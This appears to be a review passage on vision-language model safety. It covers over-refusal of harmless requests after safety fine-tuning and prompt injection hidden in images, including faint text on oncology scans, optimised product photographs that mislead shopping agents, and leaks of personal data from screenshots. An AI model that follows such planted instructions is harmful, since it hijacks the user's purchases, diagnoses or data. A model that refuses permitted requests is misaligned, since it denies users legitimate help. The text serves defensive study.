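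Even when the image and the text are each harmless, the text can help predict whether the pair is unsafe. *What Does a Safety Label Measure?* (2026) tested 14 models on 1,400 such cases from HoliSafe. It used AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen unsafe case gets a higher risk score than a randomly chosen safe one, so guessing gives 0.5. One model reached 0.914 from the request alone. For seven of the 14 models, the text-only score ranked the cases better than the score based on the scene. The harmful questions were apparently worded differently enough from the harmless ones to be recognised without the image.

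The same study compared cases with identical instructions but different images on the embodied tasks of another benchmark, MSSBench. Every model scored close to chance. High scores on HoliSafe are therefore weak evidence that a model uses the image to judge safety, and a model trained on the dataset could learn to rely on the same clues as a shortcut.

### Refusing too much and forgetting

Safety data can make a model refuse harmless requests. When Zong and colleagues trained LLaVA on VLGuard without the 5,000 ordinary examples, it answered only 41.6% of XSTest's safe questions, such as how to kill (stop) a Python process. Adding ordinary examples brought this back to about 81%, and text-only examples worked as well as those with images. The model's scores on general visual benchmarks hardly changed either way, so a developer who checked only those scores would have missed the problem.

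Over-refusal also affects ordinary questions about pictures. Lee and colleagues gave their models harmless image questions from VLGuard and counted answers containing refusal phrases. Qwen2.5-VL-7B refused 0.2% of them before safety training, 7.0% after training on the 1,400 examples, and 42.3% after Pragma-VL, which was designed to balance safety against helpfulness for each request. Counting phrases may exaggerate the rate a little, since a helpful answer can contain a refusal phrase, but this is unlikely to explain the sixfold difference between the two training methods.

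The safety gains on VLSBench came with a loss of ability. Qwen2-VL-7B's score on MM-Vet, a test of open-ended visual questions, fell from 53.8 to 46.5 after text-only fine-tuning and to 30.3 after fine-tuning with images, which had made the model safest. Zong and colleagues found no such loss when they fine-tuned LLaVA on the same image dataset mixed with ordinary examples, so the loss may depend on the model and the data mixture.

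Visual training can also cause a language model to lose safety behavior it learned earlier. Zong and colleagues found that Vicuna complied with 9.5% of XSTest's unsafe text requests, while LLaVA-1.5, which adds visual training to Vicuna, complied with 26.5%. A classifier flagged 247 of LLaVA's training examples as unsafe, but retraining without them lowered the rate only to 22.5%. Mixing VLGuard into the visual training data from the start lowered it to 4.0%, although VLGuard made up only 0.3% of the data. Developers who include safety examples during visual training may avoid having to repair the model afterwards.

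Newer tests try to separate good judgment from blanket caution. For *VSCBench*, Geng, Li and colleagues (2025) collected 3,600 similar image-text pairs that differ in whether they are safe. They tried four remedies for models that refused too much or too little, and found that even the effective ones made the models less useful. In *EviSafe*, Li and Liu (2026) also change the important evidence in a scene and check whether the model's response changes with it. For example, a model that warns about a campfire would fail if it gave the same warning after the fire was replaced with a basin of water.

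### Developers' tests and separate classifiers

Developers of commercial models seldom release their safety data, so outsiders must rely on reported tests. A general result, such as Google DeepMind's for Gemma 4, combines harmful questions with irrelevant pictures and harmless questions that a picture makes dangerous. Separate refusal rates for each combination, including harmless requests about alarming pictures, would be much more informative.

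Developers can also place a separate classifier beside the model to check requests or answers. This doesn't change the model's weights, so it can't cause forgetting, though the classifier can block harmless requests. A classifier that takes only the image as input misses most of the difficult cases. Hu and colleagues ran two widely used detectors of explicit images on VLSBench, and neither flagged a single image. A classifier that takes both the image and the text, like the version of Llama Guard they used to measure leakage, can in principle judge the combination. But for VLSBench they used GPT-4o as the judge, because they found it more effective when the text doesn't reveal the harm.

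Image-aware classifiers need the same kind of data as the models they protect. *Reading, Not Manipulating* trains a detector on 1,000 examples from each HoliSafe category. The detector's input is the set of scores that a mixture-of-experts model uses to send each token to a few of its many subnetworks. HoliSafe's wording reveals many of the labels, so such a detector could learn to recognise the wording. The study also tests the detector on two datasets not used for training. This is a useful check, although in one of them, MM-SafetyBench, the text and image together always make a harmful request.

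Checking the model's answer may be easier than checking the request. A question about cold hands looks harmless without the picture, but an answer that recommends putting them in the fire is plainly dangerous from the text alone. In the failures that Xiao and colleagues examined, 63% of the answers discussed the risky part of the picture, so a text-only classifier would have had something to detect. The other 37% didn't mention it, so a classifier would have needed the image to detect the problem.

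## Instructions hidden in screenshots and documents

Someone who uses a picture to get around a model's refusals usually wants the harmful answer. In a prompt injection, by contrast, the instruction comes from a third party and the user is the victim. Refusal training gives little protection against prompt injection because the instruction is often something the model would rightly do if a user asked, such as adding an item to a shopping basket or sending a file.

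The damage can be much greater when the model is an agent, which carries out a task through a series of actions. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 2.5 Computer Use Model Card* describes a model that receives the user's request, a screenshot and a history of its recent actions, and returns the next action, such as a mouse click or typing. If a user asks an agent like this to buy a fruit bowl, every seller's photograph on the page becomes part of its input, and a dishonest seller only has to influence one click. A coding assistant misled in the same way could put an attacker's change into a company's software.

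### Readable text and optimised pixels

The simplest method is to write the instruction in the picture, perhaps in tiny or faint letters. The model reads it like any other text in an image, so the attacker doesn't need the model's weights or any optimisation. Alternatively, the attacker can optimise the pixels, so that a person inspecting the image finds no text to read. However, optimised noise rarely made models produce a chosen phrase in Liu and Lao's tests.

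Attacks on commercial models have a stronger record with readable text than with optimised pixels. Readable text in images has changed cancer findings from GPT-4o and two Claude models, and anyone with access to the image file could add it. Optimised pixels have also redirected agents built on GPT-4o, but only in a test environment and less often than written instructions did.

### One photograph on a shopping page

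That result comes from Wu, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *Dissecting Adversarial Robustness of Multimodal LM Agents*. They wrote 200 adversarial tasks for VisualWebArena, a test environment with a classifieds site, a forum and a shop. The attacker is an ordinary user of the site who can change only their own listing, by adding text or altering one photograph with ε set to 16/256. The photograph fills less than 5% of the screenshot.

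Some of the attacks are meant to make the agent take an action the user didn't request, such as leaving a review. Others are meant to make it believe something false about an item, such as its colour or price. A program checks whether each attack achieved the attacker's goal. The researchers used only tasks that a good agent could complete without an attack, and they started the agent on the page with the altered listing. Their rates therefore measure how often attacks succeed once a capable agent has encountered them.

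Added text succeeded 40% of the time against an agent based on GPT-4o. For altered photographs, the result depended on how the agent processed images. Many agents use a captioner, a smaller model that describes each picture in words for the main model. If the captioner is an open model, the attacker can optimise the photograph directly against it. This put the attacker's content into 92% of the captions, and the GPT-4o agent reached the attacker's goal 31% of the time. It acted on roughly a third of the false captions, even though it also had the screenshot. Under the same attack, an agent based on the older GPT-4V reached the attacker's goal 67% of the time.

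Without an open captioner, the attacker has to rely on transfer. Wu and colleagues optimised photographs on four public CLIP encoders to move each picture's vector towards that of a description the attacker had chosen. When GPT-4o wrote its own captions, 38% of them were wrong in the intended way and the attack succeeded 19% of the time. Without captions, the success rate fell to 10%. These attacks work by making the model misdescribe a picture, and this kind of error seems to transfer better than a jailbreak.

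Page layout also made a large difference. In a separate simulation, the CLIP attack succeeded 13% of the time when the picture was one-sixteenth the size of the screenshot and other text described it correctly. It succeeded 55% of the time when the picture was half the size of the screenshot and had no such text. Wu and colleagues suggest that phone apps, where one photograph can take up much of the screen, may be more vulnerable.

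### Adding a second model

Developers often add components to help an agent complete its tasks. An evaluator reviews a finished attempt and can ask for another. A value function scores several possible actions so that a search program can choose the best one. Either might also catch an attack. Wu and colleagues tested this with GPT-4o and the captioner attack, which succeeded 31% of the time with no added component:

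| Components that received the false caption | Agent with an evaluator | Agent with a value function |
|---|---|---|
| Main model only | 25% | 26% |
| Added component only | 8% | 8% |
| Both | 36% | 38% |

An added component helped when it received an accurate caption, but did harm when the caption came from the attacker. An evaluator given the attacker's caption approved more of the attacker's actions and sometimes rejected good attempts, with feedback that pointed the agent towards the attacker's goal. There were at most 200 tasks, so the increase from 31% to 36% amounts to no more than ten tasks, and its size is uncertain. Even if the added component did no harm, it gave no protection when it received the same false information as the main model.

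The researchers also tried several defences. They marked the page content as separate from the user's request and told the model to ignore hostile instructions and trust the screenshot over the text. This did not help, and neither did telling the model to stop as soon as it noticed an inconsistency. Having GPT-4o paraphrase the untrusted text reduced the attack's success rate only from 31% to 27.5%.

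One defence against the captioner attack was to have GPT-4o describe each picture separately and replace any caption that disagreed with its description. This brought the attack's success rate close to zero, but it requires many extra calls to the model because 70% of the pages had more than ten images. An attacker could also switch to the CLIP attack, which had corrupted 38% of GPT-4o's own captions.

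### Text printed on medical images

A model that only writes text can still cause harm if people act on what it writes. In *Prompt injection attacks on vision language models in oncology*, Clusmann, Ferber and colleagues (2025) used images from 18 patients with confirmed cancers, with three images each from CT, MRI, ultrasound, endoscopy, microscope slides and photographs of skin. They asked four commercial models to describe each image and complete a structured report, with and without an added instruction to report a healthy organ.

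The instruction appeared in the text prompt, in the image itself or in the image before it. When it was in an image, it was in large high-contrast letters, in faint letters or in tiny ones. Across 594 attacks, the researchers measured how often each model failed to report the lesion:

| Model | Lesions missed, no attack | Lesions missed, with attack | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 35% | 70% | 33% |
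| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 17% | 57% | 40% |
| GPT-4o | 22% | 89% | 67% |
| Reka Core | 41% | 92% | 51% |

The attack success rate here is roughly the difference between the two miss rates, so it leaves out lesions the model would have missed anyway.

Faint letters worked about as well as clear ones on GPT-4o and Reka Core but less well on the Claude models. Claude 3 Opus missed 14% of lesions with faint text, compared with 35% with no attack. A faint instruction to ignore a tumour is unlikely to improve diagnosis, so the difference is probably due to how much results vary in small groups of images.

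Clusmann and colleagues tried asking the models to behave ethically, and having a second copy of the model check the first answer for signs of manipulation. The second copy received the same altered image. Neither measure worked on Claude 3 Opus, GPT-4o or Reka Core, alone or combined. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the ethical prompt reduced the share of reports that missed the lesion from 64.8% to 27.8% of 54 cases. Some of the remaining misses may be ordinary errors, since this model missed 17% of lesions without an attack.

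The attacker needs access to the image before the model receives it. Clusmann and colleagues suggest this could happen through an outside imaging provider, an unprotected disc or a malicious browser extension. The attacker could also replace the scan, but hidden text leaves the picture looking normal to a doctor. The four models are now old, so these success rates shouldn't be applied to current ones.

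### Private information in a picture

An agent that reads screenshots will also come across passwords, addresses and account numbers. Wang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *VisualLeakBench*, tested how readily four newer systems repeat such details. They generated 1,000 images. Half contained a harmful request as written text, which the model had to transcribe. The other half showed a sticky note with personal data, and the user claimed to have written the note and to be unable to read it. The researchers then repeated the sticky-note test with a system prompt (standing instructions from the developer) that told the model to protect such data:

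| System | Repeated harmful text | Revealed personal data | Revealed personal data, defensive prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 14.2% | 74.4% | 2.2% |
| Grok 4 | 20.6% | 20.4% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 79.2% | 38.2% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 78.6% | 60.6% | 60.6% |

Claude usually added a privacy warning, but only after copying out the data. The warning might help a person, but a program that passes the answer to another tool would pass on the data too. Wang and colleagues therefore counted these answers as leaks. A scorer that looked for cautious wording first would have put Claude's rate at about 28%.

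The defensive prompt's failure on Gemini is puzzling because the same prompt cut Gemini's leaks from 50% to zero on 24 real screenshots, and from 89.6% to zero when the data was plain text. Wang and colleagues conclude that the defence depends on the visual format and fails on their artificial sticky notes. That may be right, but Gemini leaked data on 303 of 500 images (60.6%) both with and without the prompt, and a prompt that eliminated leaks elsewhere would normally change at least a few answers. A technical fault, such as the prompt not reaching the model in that run, would produce the same result. Either way, a developer who adds a defensive prompt has to test it on the kinds of image the product will receive.

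These results are only indirect evidence about prompt injection, because in both tests the model does what the user asks. Reading a user's own note aloud can also be the right response, especially for someone with poor eyesight. When the user claimed to have a visual impairment, GPT-5.2 revealed the data 72.9% of the time, up from 36.5% with the original wording on the same sample. The study also counted partial transcriptions as safe, so some of Grok's apparent caution could be poor reading of longer strings. Grok revealed 77.2% of four-digit PINs but no passwords or card numbers.

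The results matter for agents because an injected instruction does more harm if the model readily copies private details. To steal a password from a user's screen, an attacker needs the agent to read it and send it somewhere. A model that does not copy the password stops the attack even if it has started following the injected instruction.

### A vendor's claim about coding assistants

In July 2026, the security vendor DeepKeep announced a vulnerability called InkJect. According to IT-Online, the company says instructions hidden in images can make models carry out unauthorised actions without alerting the user. It lists GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 Mini, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.5 among the affected models. Press coverage has repeated the company's account, but no independent team appears to have confirmed it, and DeepKeep has a commercial interest in the problem.

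The general type of attack is credible. Digital Trends' *Researchers hid a prompt injection inside a PNG* reports that two other researchers, Sudipta Chattopadhyay and Murali Ediga, used an image file to get malicious instructions past an AI code reviewer. *How Agentic AI Coding Assistants Become the Attacker's Shell* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes how hidden instructions in outside files can make coding assistants run unauthorised commands, though its warning is not specific to images. Neither source confirms that InkJect works on the models DeepKeep names.

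### What repeated attempts do to a low success rate

If each attempt succeeds with probability p and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If an attack succeeds 1% of the time, the chance of at least one success in 100 independent attempts is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. A low success rate per attempt may therefore offer little protection against a persistent attacker.

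Real attempts are not independent, because some attacks and situations are much more promising than others. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports success rates of 4.7% after one attempt, 33.6% after ten and 63% after 100 in a test by the security firm Gray Swan. Starting from 4.7%, the formula predicts 38% after ten attempts and 99% after 100.

Screenshots seem to have been an especially weak point in early 2026. According to VentureBeat's report on the February system card for Claude Opus 4.6, every attack failed in a restricted coding environment, even with 200 attempts. When the model operated a graphical interface, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. After 200 attempts, the success rate was 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with them.

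Anthropic reported much lower rates in its system card for Claude Opus 5, released in July. In the computer-use test, the model operates a graphical interface, and an automated attacker makes 200 attempts in each of 14 scenarios. The browser test has 129 scenarios with ten attempts each, and the attack reaches the model through screenshots or the text of the page. These are the rates with extended reasoning, with the number of scenarios in which at least one attempt succeeded:

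| Model | Computer use, no safeguards | Computer use, incoming content checked | Browser, no safeguards | Browser, incoming content and actions checked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 7.14% (7 of 14) | 5.11% (8 of 14) | 31.5% (81 of 129) | 0.08% (1 of 129) |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 0.82% (4 of 14) | 0.46% (3 of 14) | 29.7% (71 of 129) | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 2.25% (4 of 14) | 1.46% (4 of 14) | 0.93% (9 of 129) | 0% |
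| Claude Opus 5 | 0.54% (1 of 14) | 0.25% (1 of 14) | 3.70% (11 of 129) | 0% |

All 15 successful attempts against Opus 5 were in one scenario, where the success rate was 7.5%, and no attempt succeeded in the other 13. The average of 0.54% is therefore misleading. If every attempt had that chance of success, 200 attempts would succeed at least once in about two-thirds of the scenarios. Checking incoming content reduced the 15 successes to seven, but a persistent attacker could still expect to succeed at least once in that scenario.

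Anthropic points out that its test favours the attacker, who can practise on the exact scenarios and try again without being caught. But a real attacker can also reach many agents with one web page, an advantage the test doesn't include. If 10,000 agents read a page and the attack works on 1% of them, it hijacks about 100.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports an estimated attack success rate of 8.5% within 15 attempts for GPT-6 Astra on Gray Swan's benchmark, with safeguards on, compared with 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol. On a different version of the benchmark, Anthropic reports 2.0% for Opus 5 without safeguards and 20.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The two companies' results are not directly comparable because OpenAI's version had 1,810 attacks and Anthropic's had 1,130. Both versions also combine computer use with coding and other tools, so neither measures how vulnerable the models are to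 screenshots alone.

### Why training is not enough

Much of this improvement probably comes from training. OpenAI trains its models against an automated attacker, and Wu and colleagues suspect that GPT-4o resisted their attacks better than GPT-4V because it had learned to prioritize some sources of instructions over others. But OpenAI said in December 2025 that the problem may never be fully solved, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*.

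Hidden instructions are hard to defend against partly because useful agents have to follow some of the text they find. A user may ask an agent to complete a form according to the directions printed on it, or to order the ingredients in a photographed recipe. An agent that ignored every instruction in an image would fail at both tasks. Agents therefore have to judge whether each instruction serves the user's request, and an attacker can keep looking for cases they misjudge. On OpenAI's internal test, Astra resisted 99.79% of indirect injections. If each attempt independently had a 0.21% chance of success, an attacker who made 100 attempts would have a 19% chance of succeeding at least once.

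Separating data from instructions is the most direct remedy, but it is hard to do with screenshots. Software can put markers around a block of text, whereas a screenshot combines the website's own buttons and a stranger's photograph in one image. Wu and colleagues' attempt failed, but it was only one experiment with 2024 models, so better methods may exist. Separation also can't stop an attack that contains no instruction. If an altered photograph makes the agent mistake another bowl for the blue one the user wanted, the agent will buy the wrong bowl while faithfully following the user's request.

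### Checking and limiting what the agent does

Developers therefore add safeguards outside the model. Anthropic's products use probes that check incoming content for injected instructions before the model acts on it. Auto mode, the strongest setting, adds a classifier that blocks dangerous actions. Anthropic reported that its original browser safeguards lowered the success rate of attacks on Claude Opus 4.5 only from 8.0% to 7.6%, while improved ones lowered it to 1.4%.

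Auto mode's results are the best evidence for using several layers. Attacks on Mythos 5 succeeded in 71 of the 129 browser scenarios without auto mode and in none with it, so most of its protection came from outside the model. The benefit depends on the layers failing in different cases. If the probes miss 10% of attacks and the classifier misses 10% of the resulting actions, only 1% get past both when the misses are unrelated, but up to 10% do when the misses overlap. Zero failures in 129 scenarios is also compatible with a true failure rate of about 2%. The developer ran these tests itself and reports no figure alongside them for how many legitimate actions the classifier blocks.

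Another safeguard is for the agent to ask the user before taking a risky action. OpenAI tested this in simulated workplaces with ambiguous instructions and complicated permissions, where an agent could cause harm by mistake. Giving GPT-5.6 Sol a policy on when to ask for approval cut unauthorised transactions from 38.0% to 7.4%. For Astra, the policy cut them from 6.8% to 4.3% but did not reduce data leaks (4.3% without the policy and 4.5% with it).

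The test covered careless mistakes rather than injection, and the policy works only if the model follows it. A hijacked model might not ask for approval, so it is safer for separate software to block the payment until the user approves it. The user still has to notice the problem, but someone who approves dozens of routine steps a day may stop reading them, and an agent that has mistaken one bowl for another will describe the purchase wrongly when it asks.

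Limiting an agent's permissions can protect the user even when nobody recognises the attack. Anthropic describes injections as especially dangerous when a model can both read private data and take actions for the user, because an attacker can use the two together to steal information. An agent that summarises suppliers' documents doesn't need access to payments, and one that compares prices doesn't need the user's email. None of these studies measures how much such limits help, but an agent with no means of paying can't be tricked into a purchase. It also can't make purchases the user wants.

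Limiting permissions would have made no difference in the cancer study, because the models only wrote reports. Clusmann and colleagues recommend that human experts check critical decisions, which here means a doctor looking at the scan as well as the report.
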